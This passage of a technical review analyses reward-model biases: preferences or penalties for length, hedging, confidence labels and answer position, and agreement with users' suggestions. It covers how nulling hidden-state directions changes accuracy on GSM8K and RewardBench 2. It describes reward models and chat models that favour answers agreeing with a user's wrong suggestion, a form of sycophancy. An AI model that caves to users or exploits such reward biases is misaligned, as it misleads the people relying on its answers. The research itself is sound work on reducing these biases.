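The fifth model, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), is much older. It builds on DeBERTa, a language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. Its training data include comparisons of summaries and of answers to research questions, as well as the HH-RLHF pairs. Its developers took no specific steps against length bias, so it shows what nulling does to a model with the classic preference for long answers.

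### Three answers to each problem

GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics word problems. For each problem, Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 100 solutions, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions average 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then prompted the same model to expand the correct solution with more explanation, more detail at each step and additional context, while keeping the same final answer. The expanded solutions are about 477 words long.

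Each reward model makes two comparisons per problem. The first is between the concise correct answer and an incorrect one of about the same length, so a preference for length helps little. The second is between the verbose correct answer and the same incorrect one. A model that ignores verbosity should be equally accurate on both. One that favours long answers will do better on the second comparison, and one that penalizes them will do worse. The team requires only that verbosity alone never make a reward model prefer a wrong answer, so scores may still be related to length in general.

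The direction p points from the mean hidden state of the concise correct answers to that of the verbose correct answers. All of these answers are meant to be correct, so p should contain little of the difference between right and wrong. The team nulls p at full strength, which cancels the rewrite's average effect on the score for the responses used to compute p. The experiment is needed to show how much of the accuracy gap comes from that average effect.

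### Accuracy before and after nulling

The table gives the share of problems on which each model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. The gap is verbose accuracy minus concise accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Concise correct, before → after | Verbose correct, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | +34.2 → +0.8 |
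| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | −11.8 → −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | −13.9 → −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | −25.0 → −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | −7.5 → −5.5 |

The four newer models all penalize the verbose rewrite, AllenAI-Llama-8B most strongly. It ranks the concise right answer above the wrong one on about 81.2% of problems, but the verbose right answer on only about 56.2%. Nulling the length direction recovers 19.3 of the 25 percentage points lost.

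Nulling p changed the newer models' accuracy on the concise answers by at most 0.7 points, which is good evidence that p has little to do with correctness on these problems. Nulling changes the score gap between answers A and B by (w·p)(p·(h_A − h_B)), so if right and wrong answers had differed much along p, concise accuracy should have changed in the models with a large w·p. AllenAI-Llama-8B clearly has a large w·p, because nulling raised its verbose accuracy by 19 points, yet its concise accuracy hardly changed.

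Skywork-Llama-8B is the exception. Its verbose accuracy rose by only 2.1 points, which is not statistically significant, and most of its gap remains. If the test problems resemble those behind the probe, nulling has removed the average penalty, so the rest of the gap must come from variation around that average. Suppose every right answer leads by 1 reward point, and the rewrite adds 2 points to half of them and takes 2 points from the other half. Half of the right answers now lose, but no edit along the average direction can fix this because the average lead hasn't changed.

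### DeBERTa's lost accuracy

DeBERTa had little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones even before the team removed the verbosity direction. In the concise comparison, where the answers are of similar length, it picked the right one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. In the verbose comparison, where the right answer is almost three times as long and always the longer of the two, its accuracy was 83.7% because it was choosing the longer answer. Removing the verbosity direction lowered that accuracy to 46.6%, which reflects the loss of this length preference rather than serious damage to the model.

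The added steps may instead have helped DeBERTa recognize a correct solution. Pairing a verbose wrong answer with a concise right one would test this. If DeBERTa responds only to length, it should prefer the verbose wrong answer about as often as it preferred the verbose right one, which would put its accuracy near 16%. Fein and colleagues didn't include such pairs. But DeBERTa is unlikely to be good at judging correctness, because it also does hardly better than chance on RewardBench 2, where it finds the best of four responses 26.4% of the time.

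The missing pairs matter for the newer models too. A policy trained to get high scores can produce long wrong answers as easily as long right ones, and removing a penalty on verbosity raises the scores of both. The experiment measures only the benefit to long right answers, not the harm from promoting long wrong ones.

### Why newer models penalize verbose answers

Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to developers overcorrecting when they curated the training data to stop reward models from favouring long answers. This is plausible because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't prevent the weight on verbosity from falling below zero. If padded answers lose more often than they win in the training pairs, and nothing else in the hidden state explains why, the loss is lowest when that weight is negative.

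There is little evidence for this explanation. The curation that Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe corrects or drops pairs whose labels people would dispute. This could weaken a length preference, since the team noticed in early experiments that pairs with contradictory preferences led reward models to learn superficial cues such as text format. But it would not explain why the preference reversed. The base model must also matter, because the three Skywork models share their data and their penalties still range from 7.5 to 13.9 points. Training the same base model with and without the curation, then measuring both on the GSM8K answers, would test the explanation.

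The penalty also doesn't apply to long answers in general. RM-Bench's easy split, like the verbose comparison, pairs a longer right answer with a shorter wrong one. In Liu, Zeng and colleagues' results, all three Skywork models are more accurate on that split than on the normal one, where both answers have the same style.

| Reward model | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|
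| Skywork-Llama-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |

Elaboration helps the right answer on RM-Bench and hurts it on GSM8K, probably because the short versions differ. RM-Bench's concise answers are summaries that leave content out, while GSM8K's are complete solutions, so expanding them mostly adds explanation that the reader doesn't need. These models may score full answers above abridged ones but also penalize padding. Consistent with this, the newer models' scores for natural answers hardly correlate with length (between −0.02 and +0.03) among 64 sampled answers to the same GSM8K problem.

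A mild penalty on padding is defensible, and many readers would also mark an answer down slightly for it. The penalty becomes a fault when it is large enough to rank a correct answer below a wrong one, as it often is in AllenAI-Llama-8B.

The rewrites might also contain mistakes that the originals lack. Fein and colleagues describe a correctness check for the original solutions but none for the expanded ones, and the model that wrote the expansions had failed each of these problems at least once in 100 attempts. A reward model should give a faulty rewrite a lower score. But the mistakes would differ from problem to problem, so removing one average direction would recover little of the accuracy lost to them. Nulling closed about three quarters of the gap in AllenAI-Llama-8B and the two Qwen models, so mistakes are probably not the main cause of the gap there. They could be the main cause in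 Skywork-Llama-8B, where nulling closed only about a quarter of it.

### Accuracy on RewardBench 2

The team then used RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, to test whether an edit fitted to school mathematics does harm elsewhere. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In the first five domains, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing would get 25%. Most of the prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks.

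Nulling the length direction lowered the five models' average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues ruled out a loss of 5 points or more with a non-inferiority test (p-values below 0.001). They chose 5 points because the top five models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard span about that range. This standard is lenient, since an edit could move a model from first place to fifth and still come close to passing. Passing the test also doesn't show that accuracy is unchanged.

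The average also hides differences between models. For the same benchmark, the table adds the rank correlation between a response's score and its length, and the average score of good responses minus that of bad ones.

| Reward model | Accuracy, before → after | Score-length correlation, before → after | Good minus bad, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4% → 24.2% | 0.611 → 0.067 | 0.005 → −0.003 |
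| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% → 69.0% | 0.465 → 0.496 | 3.65 → 3.52 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% → 85.4% | 0.296 → 0.305 | 10.68 → 10.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% → 77.9% | 0.369 → 0.441 | 2.81 → 2.49 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% → 89.5% | 0.267 → 0.305 | 20.22 → 19.84 |

We can't use DeBERTa to test whether the edit preserves judgement, because its accuracy was already at chance before the edit. Among the newer models, AllenAI-Llama-8B lost the most accuracy, 1.9 points or roughly 35 prompts. It also gained the most on verbose GSM8K answers.

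The total scores could hide a larger loss in one domain. Fein and colleagues report 89.4% for Skywork-Llama-8B, whereas the leaderboard, which weights all six domains equally, lists 84.1. Fein and colleagues probably weighted every prompt equally, because weighting the published domain scores by number of prompts gives totals within about a point of theirs for all four newer models. The 183 mathematics prompts would then make up about a tenth of the total, so a 10-point drop in mathematics would lower it by only about 1 point. Scores for each domain before and after nulling would show whether any domain had such a loss.

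### A correction or a new bias

Removing p reduced DeBERTa's correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067. The team computed p from school mathematics alone, yet removing it eliminated nearly all of the length effect on questions about facts, safety and many other topics. In this model, a single direction seems to account for most of the length effect across very different kinds of text.

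The correlation rose in the newer models, but the rise is clearly larger than sampling error only in AllenAI-Llama-8B, where the 95% intervals before and after don't overlap. (For Skywork-Llama-8B, the published interval for the new correlation, 0.256 to 0.298, doesn't contain the correlation's value, 0.305, so one of these numbers must be wrong.) Fein and colleagues regard the increases as the expected result of undoing an overcorrection, and the direction of the change follows from the algebra for a head with a negative weight on length. The increase therefore confirms that p tracks length on new text, but it doesn't show whether the new scores are better.

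Zero may not be the right target for this correlation either, since even a perfect reward model could have a positive one. The calculation pools responses to all prompts, so the result depends on how often the longer response is better and on whether prompts that need long answers also tend to get high scores. But AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation was already 0.369, so the rise to 0.441 is a correction only if the model had been scoring long responses on RewardBench 2 too low.

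The other two measurements suggest that the model hadn't been marking down good long responses. If it had, nulling the direction should have made it more accurate, but accuracy fell. The average score advantage of good responses also shrank by 0.32, or 11%, which by the formula for the gap is what the direction had been contributing. Since the head's weight on p is negative in this model, bad responses must on average lie further along p than good ones. The verbosity penalty was therefore helping AllenAI-Llama-8B to separate good responses from bad ones on RewardBench 2.

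Fein and colleagues instead interpret the smaller advantage as a sign that the edit removed false signals that had inflated some scores and deflated others. That could be true of Skywork-Qwen-8B, whose advantage shrank by 6% with no loss of accuracy. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the loss of useful information is the simpler explanation. The edit corrected a real fault on GSM8K but probably added a mild bias towards long responses elsewhere. To keep the correction without the bias, an engineer could try an α below 1 or apply the edit only to mathematics prompts.

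A more direct test would use only the prompts where the edit changed the winning response. If the new winners are longer, the edit is a correction if they are right more often than the old ones, and has introduced a bias if they are wrong more often. Comparing accuracy on RM-Bench's easy and hard splits before and after the edit would also help.

Skywork-Qwen-8B is the clearest success. Its accuracy on verbose GSM8K answers rose by 10.4 points, its RewardBench 2 accuracy stayed the same, and its correlation with length changed by less than 0.01.

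### What the direction contains

The rewriting prompt changed several things. The verbose answers contain more explanation, but they probably also contain more repetition, and their tone may be closer to a tutor's. Because p comes from the last token, it can also reflect differences in how the answers end, for instance if the expanded solutions tend to close with a summary. The GSM8K results would look the same whichever of these differences the reward head responds to.

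Fein and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They describe what they measure as a preference about information density as well as length, and cite earlier work that separates the two. Their RewardBench 2 results show that length is at least part of what they measure. In the Skywork models, the change in score grows roughly linearly with response length. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, it stays small up to about 2,000 characters and then increases, reaching around 20% for the longest responses. The same method therefore finds a direction that behaves differently across models.

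Controlled rewrites could separate the effect of length from that of explanation. One set would lengthen answers only by repetition, and another would add explanation while cutting other words to keep the length the same. Each set would give a difference-of-means direction. The angle between the two directions would show whether the model represents length and explanation separately, and the dot product of each with w would show which one the score depends on. If the penalty lay mostly along the repetition direction, an engineer might choose to leave it in place, since few users want repetitive answers.

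The choice of examples also limits where a direction is useful. For a best-of-N test on open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues fitted a new direction instead of reusing the one from GSM8K. They used the two longest and two shortest of 64 sampled responses to each prompt. These pairs avoid the quirks of a rewriting prompt, but they aren't matched for quality, so the new direction may represent thoroughness as well as length.

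## Removing a hedging direction: tone against correctness

A single phrase can change an answer's tone, so hedging avoids most of the doubts about the verbose rewrites. Fein and colleagues computed a hedging direction p from pairs of answers that were identical except that one opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The direction points from the unhedged version to the hedged one.

They also set out how a reward model that can answer the question should order four responses:

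r(correct, flat) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, flat)

Hedging should lower the score of a correct answer, because it makes the answer less useful, and raise the score of a wrong one, because it makes the answer less misleading. A constant penalty for hedging can't do this, because it lowers both scores. Removing the hedging direction p removes only the average change due to hedging, so any part of the change that depends on whether the answer is correct would remain.

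### The penalty for hedging

The test questions come from a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, MMLU (exam questions), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (a broad mix of tasks). Before nulling, the models usually scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. This held in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, which preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time.

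Adding the hedging phrase only to the correct answer cut accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. In the table, accuracy with a hedge is the mean over the four datasets, and adding the penalty to it gives the accuracy when neither answer is hedged.

| Reward model | Penalty in points, before → after | Accuracy, correct answer hedged | Accuracy, both answers flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 40.1% → 49.1% | 49.5% → 45.5% |
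| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 28.1% → 59.5% | 58.7% → 58.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 53.1% → 74.2% | 76.2% → 76.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 52.1% → 74.5% | 74.7% → 75.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 45.7% → 72.2% | 72.8% → 73.0% |

Nulling the hedging direction brought the penalty to within 2 points of zero in the four newer models. Their accuracy on flat answers changed by at most 0.7 points, so they can distinguish correct from incorrect answers to these questions without that direction.

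A single direction also captures hedging better than it captures length. Fein and colleagues trained logistic classifiers to tell hedged from flat answers and measured their AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random hedged answer above a random flat one. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 across the five models. After the team removed one direction, new classifiers reached 0.52 to 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. After the same procedure for length, the AUC was still as high as 0.77, in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

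The penalty on hedging probably comes from the preference labels. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that an earlier reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human preference data the study examined, annotators also tended to reject hedged texts, but they didn't favour emphatic ones.

Some penalty for hedging may be reasonable in text that models write naturally. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of language models' errors, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A reward model that can't check an answer could therefore be slightly more accurate if it penalized hedges. The signal is weak, though, with an AUC of 0.56 for separating correct from incorrect answers. It is absent from the experiment by Fein and colleagues, because they add the hedging phrase whether or not the answer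 is right.

### Hedging on questions the model gets wrong

Once the average penalty is gone, the effect of a hedge depends on the question. Each cell below shows how often a model preferred the flat correct answer to the hedged one after nulling. The number before the slash covers questions where the model ranked the flat correct answer above the wrong one, and the number after it covers the rest.

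| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 61.9% / 40.1% | 58.3% / 39.2% | 59.8% / 37.7% | 56.7% / 43.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 66.8% / 44.6% | 62.7% / 41.6% | 65.1% / 27.3% | 58.3% / 40.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 73.6% / 60.8% | 69.6% / 49.7% | 72.0% / 32.4% | 55.5% / 49.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 73.3% / 47.2% | 75.1% / 40.6% | 76.5% / 13.4% | 62.4% / 32.5% |
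| Skywork-Llama-8B | 59.9% / 50.8% | 65.4% / 33.7% | 74.3% / 23.1% | 58.6% / 47.3% |

On questions they ranked correctly, all five models preferred the flat version on every dataset. On questions they ranked incorrectly, they mostly preferred the hedged version. The two exceptions were on GSM8K, where Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the flat version 60.8% of the time and Skywork-Llama-8B split about evenly. Skywork-Qwen-8B was also within a percentage point of an even split on MMLU and BigBench.

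The hedging penalty had hidden most of this difference. Before nulling, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the unhedged version higher on 99.7% of the MMLU questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it didn't. Fein and colleagues take the pattern after nulling as a sign that the model's uncertainty affects how it scores a hedge. If so, the hidden state contains an estimate of correctness separate from tone, and the edited score combines the two sensibly.

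DeBERTa's results give reason to doubt that reading. It ranks these questions no better than chance, yet its two numbers differ by 19 points on average, about as much as Skywork-Qwen-8B's. The way the team sorted the questions can explain this. A model "gets a question right" when the flat correct answer scores high, and part of that high score is noise tied to the exact wording. Adding a phrase changes the wording and removes that boost, so the hedged version tends to score lower. On questions the model gets wrong, noise has tended to lower the flat answer's score, so the hedged version tends to score higher. Sorting the questions by the scores of a third wording, such as "It is X", would remove most of this effect.

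A fairer comparison using the published numbers is between all correct answers and all wrong ones. After nulling, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong MMLU answer 69.7% of the time. For correct answers, the rate was 30.4% on questions the model ranked correctly and 50.3% on the others, so the rate for all correct answers must be between those two. The hedge therefore raised the scores of wrong answers more often than those of correct ones. The same holds in 8 of the 20 combinations, all with newer models, whatever share of questions the model ranked correctly. In the other 12, the result depends on that share.

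In several newer models, then, the effect of a hedge depends on whether the answer is right. This may only be because a hedge makes the model less sensitive to the answer, which lowers high scores and raises low ones. If so, the score gap between correct and wrong answers would be smaller when they are hedged than when they are unhedged, but Fein and colleagues don't report the hedged gap.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found a similar dependence in Qwen3-4B, a model that writes text. Strengthening 20 features for uncertainty inside the model made its answers more hedged. Answers about improbable events became more uncertain as the boost grew, while answers about probable events shifted only slightly, and that shift didn't grow with the boost.

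### Confidence labels

Writers can also state their confidence as a numerical score. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended random confidence scores to RewardBench responses and compared identical responses with high (7 to 10) and low (0 to 3) scores. ArmoRM favoured the high-confidence versions both of responses that annotators had chosen and of those they had rejected.

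Fein and colleagues used the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numerical scores, because some models favour particular numbers. For each question they recorded whether the reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, and which label it preferred on that correct answer. They then computed the rank correlation between the two. A positive value means the model tends to favour higher confidence on questions it gets right. Finally, they computed a direction for each label and nulled all of them at three strengths.

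| Reward model | Unedited | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

A model that prefers "high" on every answer gets a correlation of zero, however good its judgement, because its preferred label never varies. Nulling at α = 1 removes the average preference for a label, so the preferred label depends on differences between answers. This doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B. At α = 1.5 the directions count with the opposite sign and half their original weight, so the model probably prefers the same label almost every time again, this time a low one.

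In the two Llama-based models, the correlation fell at α = 1 even though the average preference was gone. The label directions must therefore also have carried useful information, favouring "high" more strongly on questions the model got right. Removing them at half strength kept most of that information. This clearly raised the correlation in AllenAI-Llama-8B, but the gain of 0.003 in Skywork-Llama-8B is well within the error of ±0.009. An engineer can't know the best strength in advance and would need to choose it using questions with known answers, separate from those used to report the result.

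The test also attaches labels only to correct answers, so it doesn't measure whether a model favours low confidence on wrong ones. After Leng and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones, it did favour low confidence on rejected responses. Fine-tuning can teach a model to treat confidence differently on good and bad answers, unlike nulling, which can only uncover a difference the model already makes.

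### A direction shared by tone and quality

On RewardBench 2, nulling the hedging direction left the newer models' accuracy almost unchanged, but it changed the size of the rewards.

| Reward model | Mean score of good minus bad responses, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.005 → 0.000 | 26.4% → 24.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 3.65 → 3.03 | 69.8% → 69.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 10.68 → 7.64 | 85.4% → 86.0% |
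| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 2.81 → 2.95 | 79.8% → 79.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 20.22 → 5.23 | 89.4% → 89.3% |

Removing the hedging direction from Skywork-Llama-8B cut the gap between the average scores of good and bad responses by 14.99, or 74%. Nearly all of the change came from the good responses, whose average fell from 18.06 to 3.34, while the average for bad responses rose from −2.16 to −1.89.

Fein and colleagues explain such narrowing as the removal of false signals. That is unlikely to account fully for a drop this large, because good responses would have to get about 15 points from sounding sure.

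The direction tracks hedging on this benchmark. The team collected 257 cases, across all five models, in which nulling changed whether the good response beat the best bad one. GPT-5.1 rated each response's expressed uncertainty on a scale from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29, against 2.40 for the previously preferred ones. But both averages are low, so the responses expressed little uncertainty even where nulling changed the outcome.

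More likely, p encodes general quality as well as tone. Anything that lowers a response's score may move the last hidden state along the same axis. If hedging does this, the difference between hedged and flat answers includes part of the quality axis, and nulling p removes that part along with tone. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes this as a general weakness of null-space projection.

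Nulling a direction p need not reduce accuracy if other directions carry the same information. Suppose a response of quality q gets 3q points through p and q points through the rest of the hidden state. Nulling p reduces its score from 4q to q, but every ranking stays the same. Skywork-Llama-8B's scores behaved much like this. The 95% interval around the gap between good and bad responses shrank from ±0.60 to about ±0.17, nearly in proportion to the gap, so the gap remained about as large relative to the spread of scores.

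Stable accuracy therefore doesn't show that a direction contains only style. In Skywork-Llama-8B, correctness can be read without the hedging direction, but that direction also carries information about quality. The length direction in the same model passes a stricter check, since nulling it shrank the score gap between good and bad responses by only 2%. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which also derives from Llama 3.1 8B, seems to keep hedging more separate from quality. Nulling the hedging direction raised its average scores for good and bad responses by similar amounts, 1.02 and 0.89, a shift that mostly cancels when two responses are compared. The cosine between p and a direction from bad to good responses would test this explanation in each model.

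Answer position, which belongs to the prompt rather than to style, gives a similar result. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D, or listed it first or last in a sentence. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, while the four newer models favoured the first over the last. Nulling position directions worked best in DeBERTa, where the standard deviation of GSM8K accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. In Skywork-Llama-8B it was almost unchanged, at 7.6 points before and 7.7 after, though the difference between first and last place in a sentence narrowed from 24.3 to 19.1 points. The same kind of edit cut that model's gap on RewardBench 2 from 20.22 to 11.86, with accuracy still at 89.4%. The change in position bias was too small to explain that drop, which again suggests that the directions overlap with quality.

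### What smaller rewards do to training

A uniform change of scale has no effect on best-of-N sampling, but it does affect reinforcement learning, which usually maximizes the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π_ref. The best policy for that objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. If β is 10 and the starting policy is equally likely to write either of two responses, a reward gap of 20.22 makes the higher-scoring one 7.6 times as likely as the other after training, but a gap of 5.23 makes it only 1.7 times as likely. Ranking accuracy is the same in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the scale of the rewards before and after any correction.

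Small reward differences can also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The bound scales as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of rewards across responses the starting policy is likely to write. If every reward difference shrank to 26% of its size, as the average gap did in Skywork-Llama-8B, V would fall by a factor of about 15 and the bound would rise by a factor of about 2.5.

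Normalizing the rewards, as Razin and colleagues do in their experiments, corrects a uniform change of scale. An engineer who normalizes with a fixed constant needs to recompute it after nulling, because the constant from the unedited model would leave the new rewards too small.

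## Agreement with the user and model-specific style: where one direction is not enough

Length and hedging are properties of the response alone, but agreement also depends on the prompt, because the same answer can agree with one user and contradict another. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so an edit that lowers the scores of all responses that agree with the user will also lower the scores of those that agree correctly.

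Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, ran into this problem early with two reward models built on Llama 2, UltraRM (13 billion parameters) and Starling-RM (7 billion). Their probe is a single linear layer that scores how sycophantic an answer is from the reward model's activations at layer 16. They first trained it on opinion questions, where every agreeing answer counted as sycophantic, and it learned to give any agreement a positive sycophancy score, even agreement that the Earth is round. They then added questions about film reviews, where agreeing counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong, along with open-ended questions and feedback on poems. The final probe, trained on about 400 examples, classified 94% of test answers correctly.

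They subtracted the probe's score S from the original reward R:

R̂ = R − λS

They set λ so that, across 32 responses about the same poem, the penalty varied about 75% as much as the reward. If the probe read the last hidden state, this would be another way of editing the reward head, replacing its weights w with w − λv, where v holds the probe's weights. Unlike nulling, which removes only the weight that the head already puts on a direction, this method subtracts a fixed amount of v, so it can penalize a feature that the head had ignored.

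To test the penalty, they had the chat model OpenChat-3.5 comment on poems after the user said "I really like the poem", "I really dislike the poem" or nothing about it. GPT-4 judged how often the comments for each opinion were more positive than the comments written without one. The difference between the two rates is the positivity gap, which is zero if the user's opinion has no effect. Best-of-N sampling on 300 poems widened the gap as N rose to 32 with UltraRM's original reward, but narrowed it with the penalty. Starling-RM's original reward already narrowed the gap, and the penalty narrowed it further.

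The experiment shows that a probe inside a reward model can change which responses best-of-N selects, but it is weaker evidence that the probe detects sycophancy. In the poem training data, the sycophantic comments are positive or negative and the non-sycophantic ones are neutral, so a probe that detects strong sentiment would also fit the labels. Selecting bland comments would also narrow the gap, and Papadatos and Freedman didn't measure whether the comments were still useful.

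### Right and wrong suggestions

Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers so they could separate good agreement from bad. They added "I think the answer is ..." to the prompt and checked whether the reward model preferred the suggested answer. Agreement with a wrong suggestion is regressive sycophancy, and agreement with a right one is progressive sycophancy. They measured the baseline rates only on questions where the model scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing.

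| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

On these questions, an ideal model would agree with 0% of wrong suggestions and 100% of right ones. DeBERTa agrees about equally often with right and wrong suggestions, which fits its chance-level accuracy. AllenAI-Llama-8B agrees with almost all right suggestions but also with most wrong ones.

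Skywork-Llama-8B ranked only 89.3% of these answers correctly when the user suggested the right answer, which is odd because it had ranked all of them correctly without a suggestion. More likely than not, any extra sentence in the prompt changes some rankings, especially on questions that the model had got right by a small margin. A preference for agreement can't explain these errors, since the user's suggestion was right. The same instability probably accounts for part of the model's agreement with wrong suggestions.

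### Removing the agreement direction

Fein and colleagues then computed a difference-of-means direction p, pointing from answers that gave a different option towards answers that repeated the user's suggestion, and nulled it. They measured rates of caving and helpful agreement before and after nulling. Caving is agreement with a wrong suggestion on questions that the model gets right on its own. Helpful agreement is agreement with a right suggestion on questions that the model gets wrong on its own, so these questions differ from those in the table above. The next table averages each rate over the four datasets.

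| Reward model | Caving, before → after | Helpful agreement, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% → 64.4% | 43.5% → 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% → 34.8% | 47.3% → 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% → 18.3% | 43.6% → 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% → 50.1% | 81.8% → 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% → 24.5% | 39.2% → 26.5% |

In AllenAI-Llama-8B on MMLU, caving fell from 50.0% to 36.2%, but helpful agreement fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. Caving fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and helpful agreement fell by more in all 17.

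Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as useful signals in the hidden state. Even without this overlap, removing the model's preference for agreement would lose some helpful agreement. Suppose the model adds a bonus a to the score of any answer that agrees with the user. That answer then wins whenever a is larger than the other answer's lead without the bonus, whether the user is right or wrong. Removing the bonus therefore stops wrong suggestions from winning this way, but it also stops right ones. To keep only the helpful effect, the bonus would have to be larger when the model is less sure of the answer.

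But a simple bonus for agreement can't explain the results for AllenAI-Llama-8B on GSM8K, where nulling raised caving from 75.6% to 88.7% and cut helpful agreement from 96.3% to 27.6%. The model preferred right answers less often, whichever answer the user had suggested. Removing that bonus should have helped the right answer when the suggestion was wrong, so p probably also contained credit for correctness. This would happen if the suggested answers in the probe data were right more often than the alternatives.

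Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often users are right. On the MMLU figures for AllenAI-Llama-8B, if the model gets 75% of questions right on its own and users are right half the time, independently of the model, the drop in caving adds 0.75 × 0.5 × 13.8 = 5.2 points of accuracy, while the drop in helpful agreement subtracts 0.25 × 0.5 × 45.4 = 5.7 points. The net loss grows if users are right more often.

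### Separating two kinds of agreement in chat models

Experiments on text-generating models suggest that the choice of examples matters. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, computed a direction from agreeing to disagreeing answers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added it to the residual stream at layer 8. On topics where the model had agreed with two opposite opinions, agreement fell by 89%. Agreement with correct factual statements started at a similar rate and fell by 14%. The hidden states for the two kinds of agreement lay in largely different subspaces, but the direction overlapped about equally with both.

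Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, computed one direction for agreement with wrong claims and another for agreement with right claims. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the two directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose again from layer 30. Adding the direction for wrong claims changed agreement with wrong claims by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and changed the other behaviours by at most 1.0 point on average.

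Like Buchan's probe, Fein and colleagues' agreement probe contrasts agreement with disagreement. It reads only the final layer. Reward models might separate the two kinds of agreement more clearly in their middle layers, as Qwen does, but this needs testing.

Using the more specific contrast at the reward head would cause a different problem. An answer that agrees with a claim is correct only if the claim is, so the difference between agreeing with wrong claims and agreeing with right ones is partly a direction for correctness. Nulling it would remove reward for being correct. Subtracting a score for wrong agreement, as Papadatos and Freedman do, would instead favor correct answers on questions of this kind, so the probe would add a judgement of correctness to the reward as well as removing a bias.

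### Text that one model finds likely

A reward model may also favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues call this model-style sensitivity. For a prompt x and response y, they first measure how predictable the response is to a language model m:

s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / (number of bytes in y)

A higher value means that m finds the text more likely. Common phrases are likely under every model, so they subtract the median of the same measure over a panel of other models:

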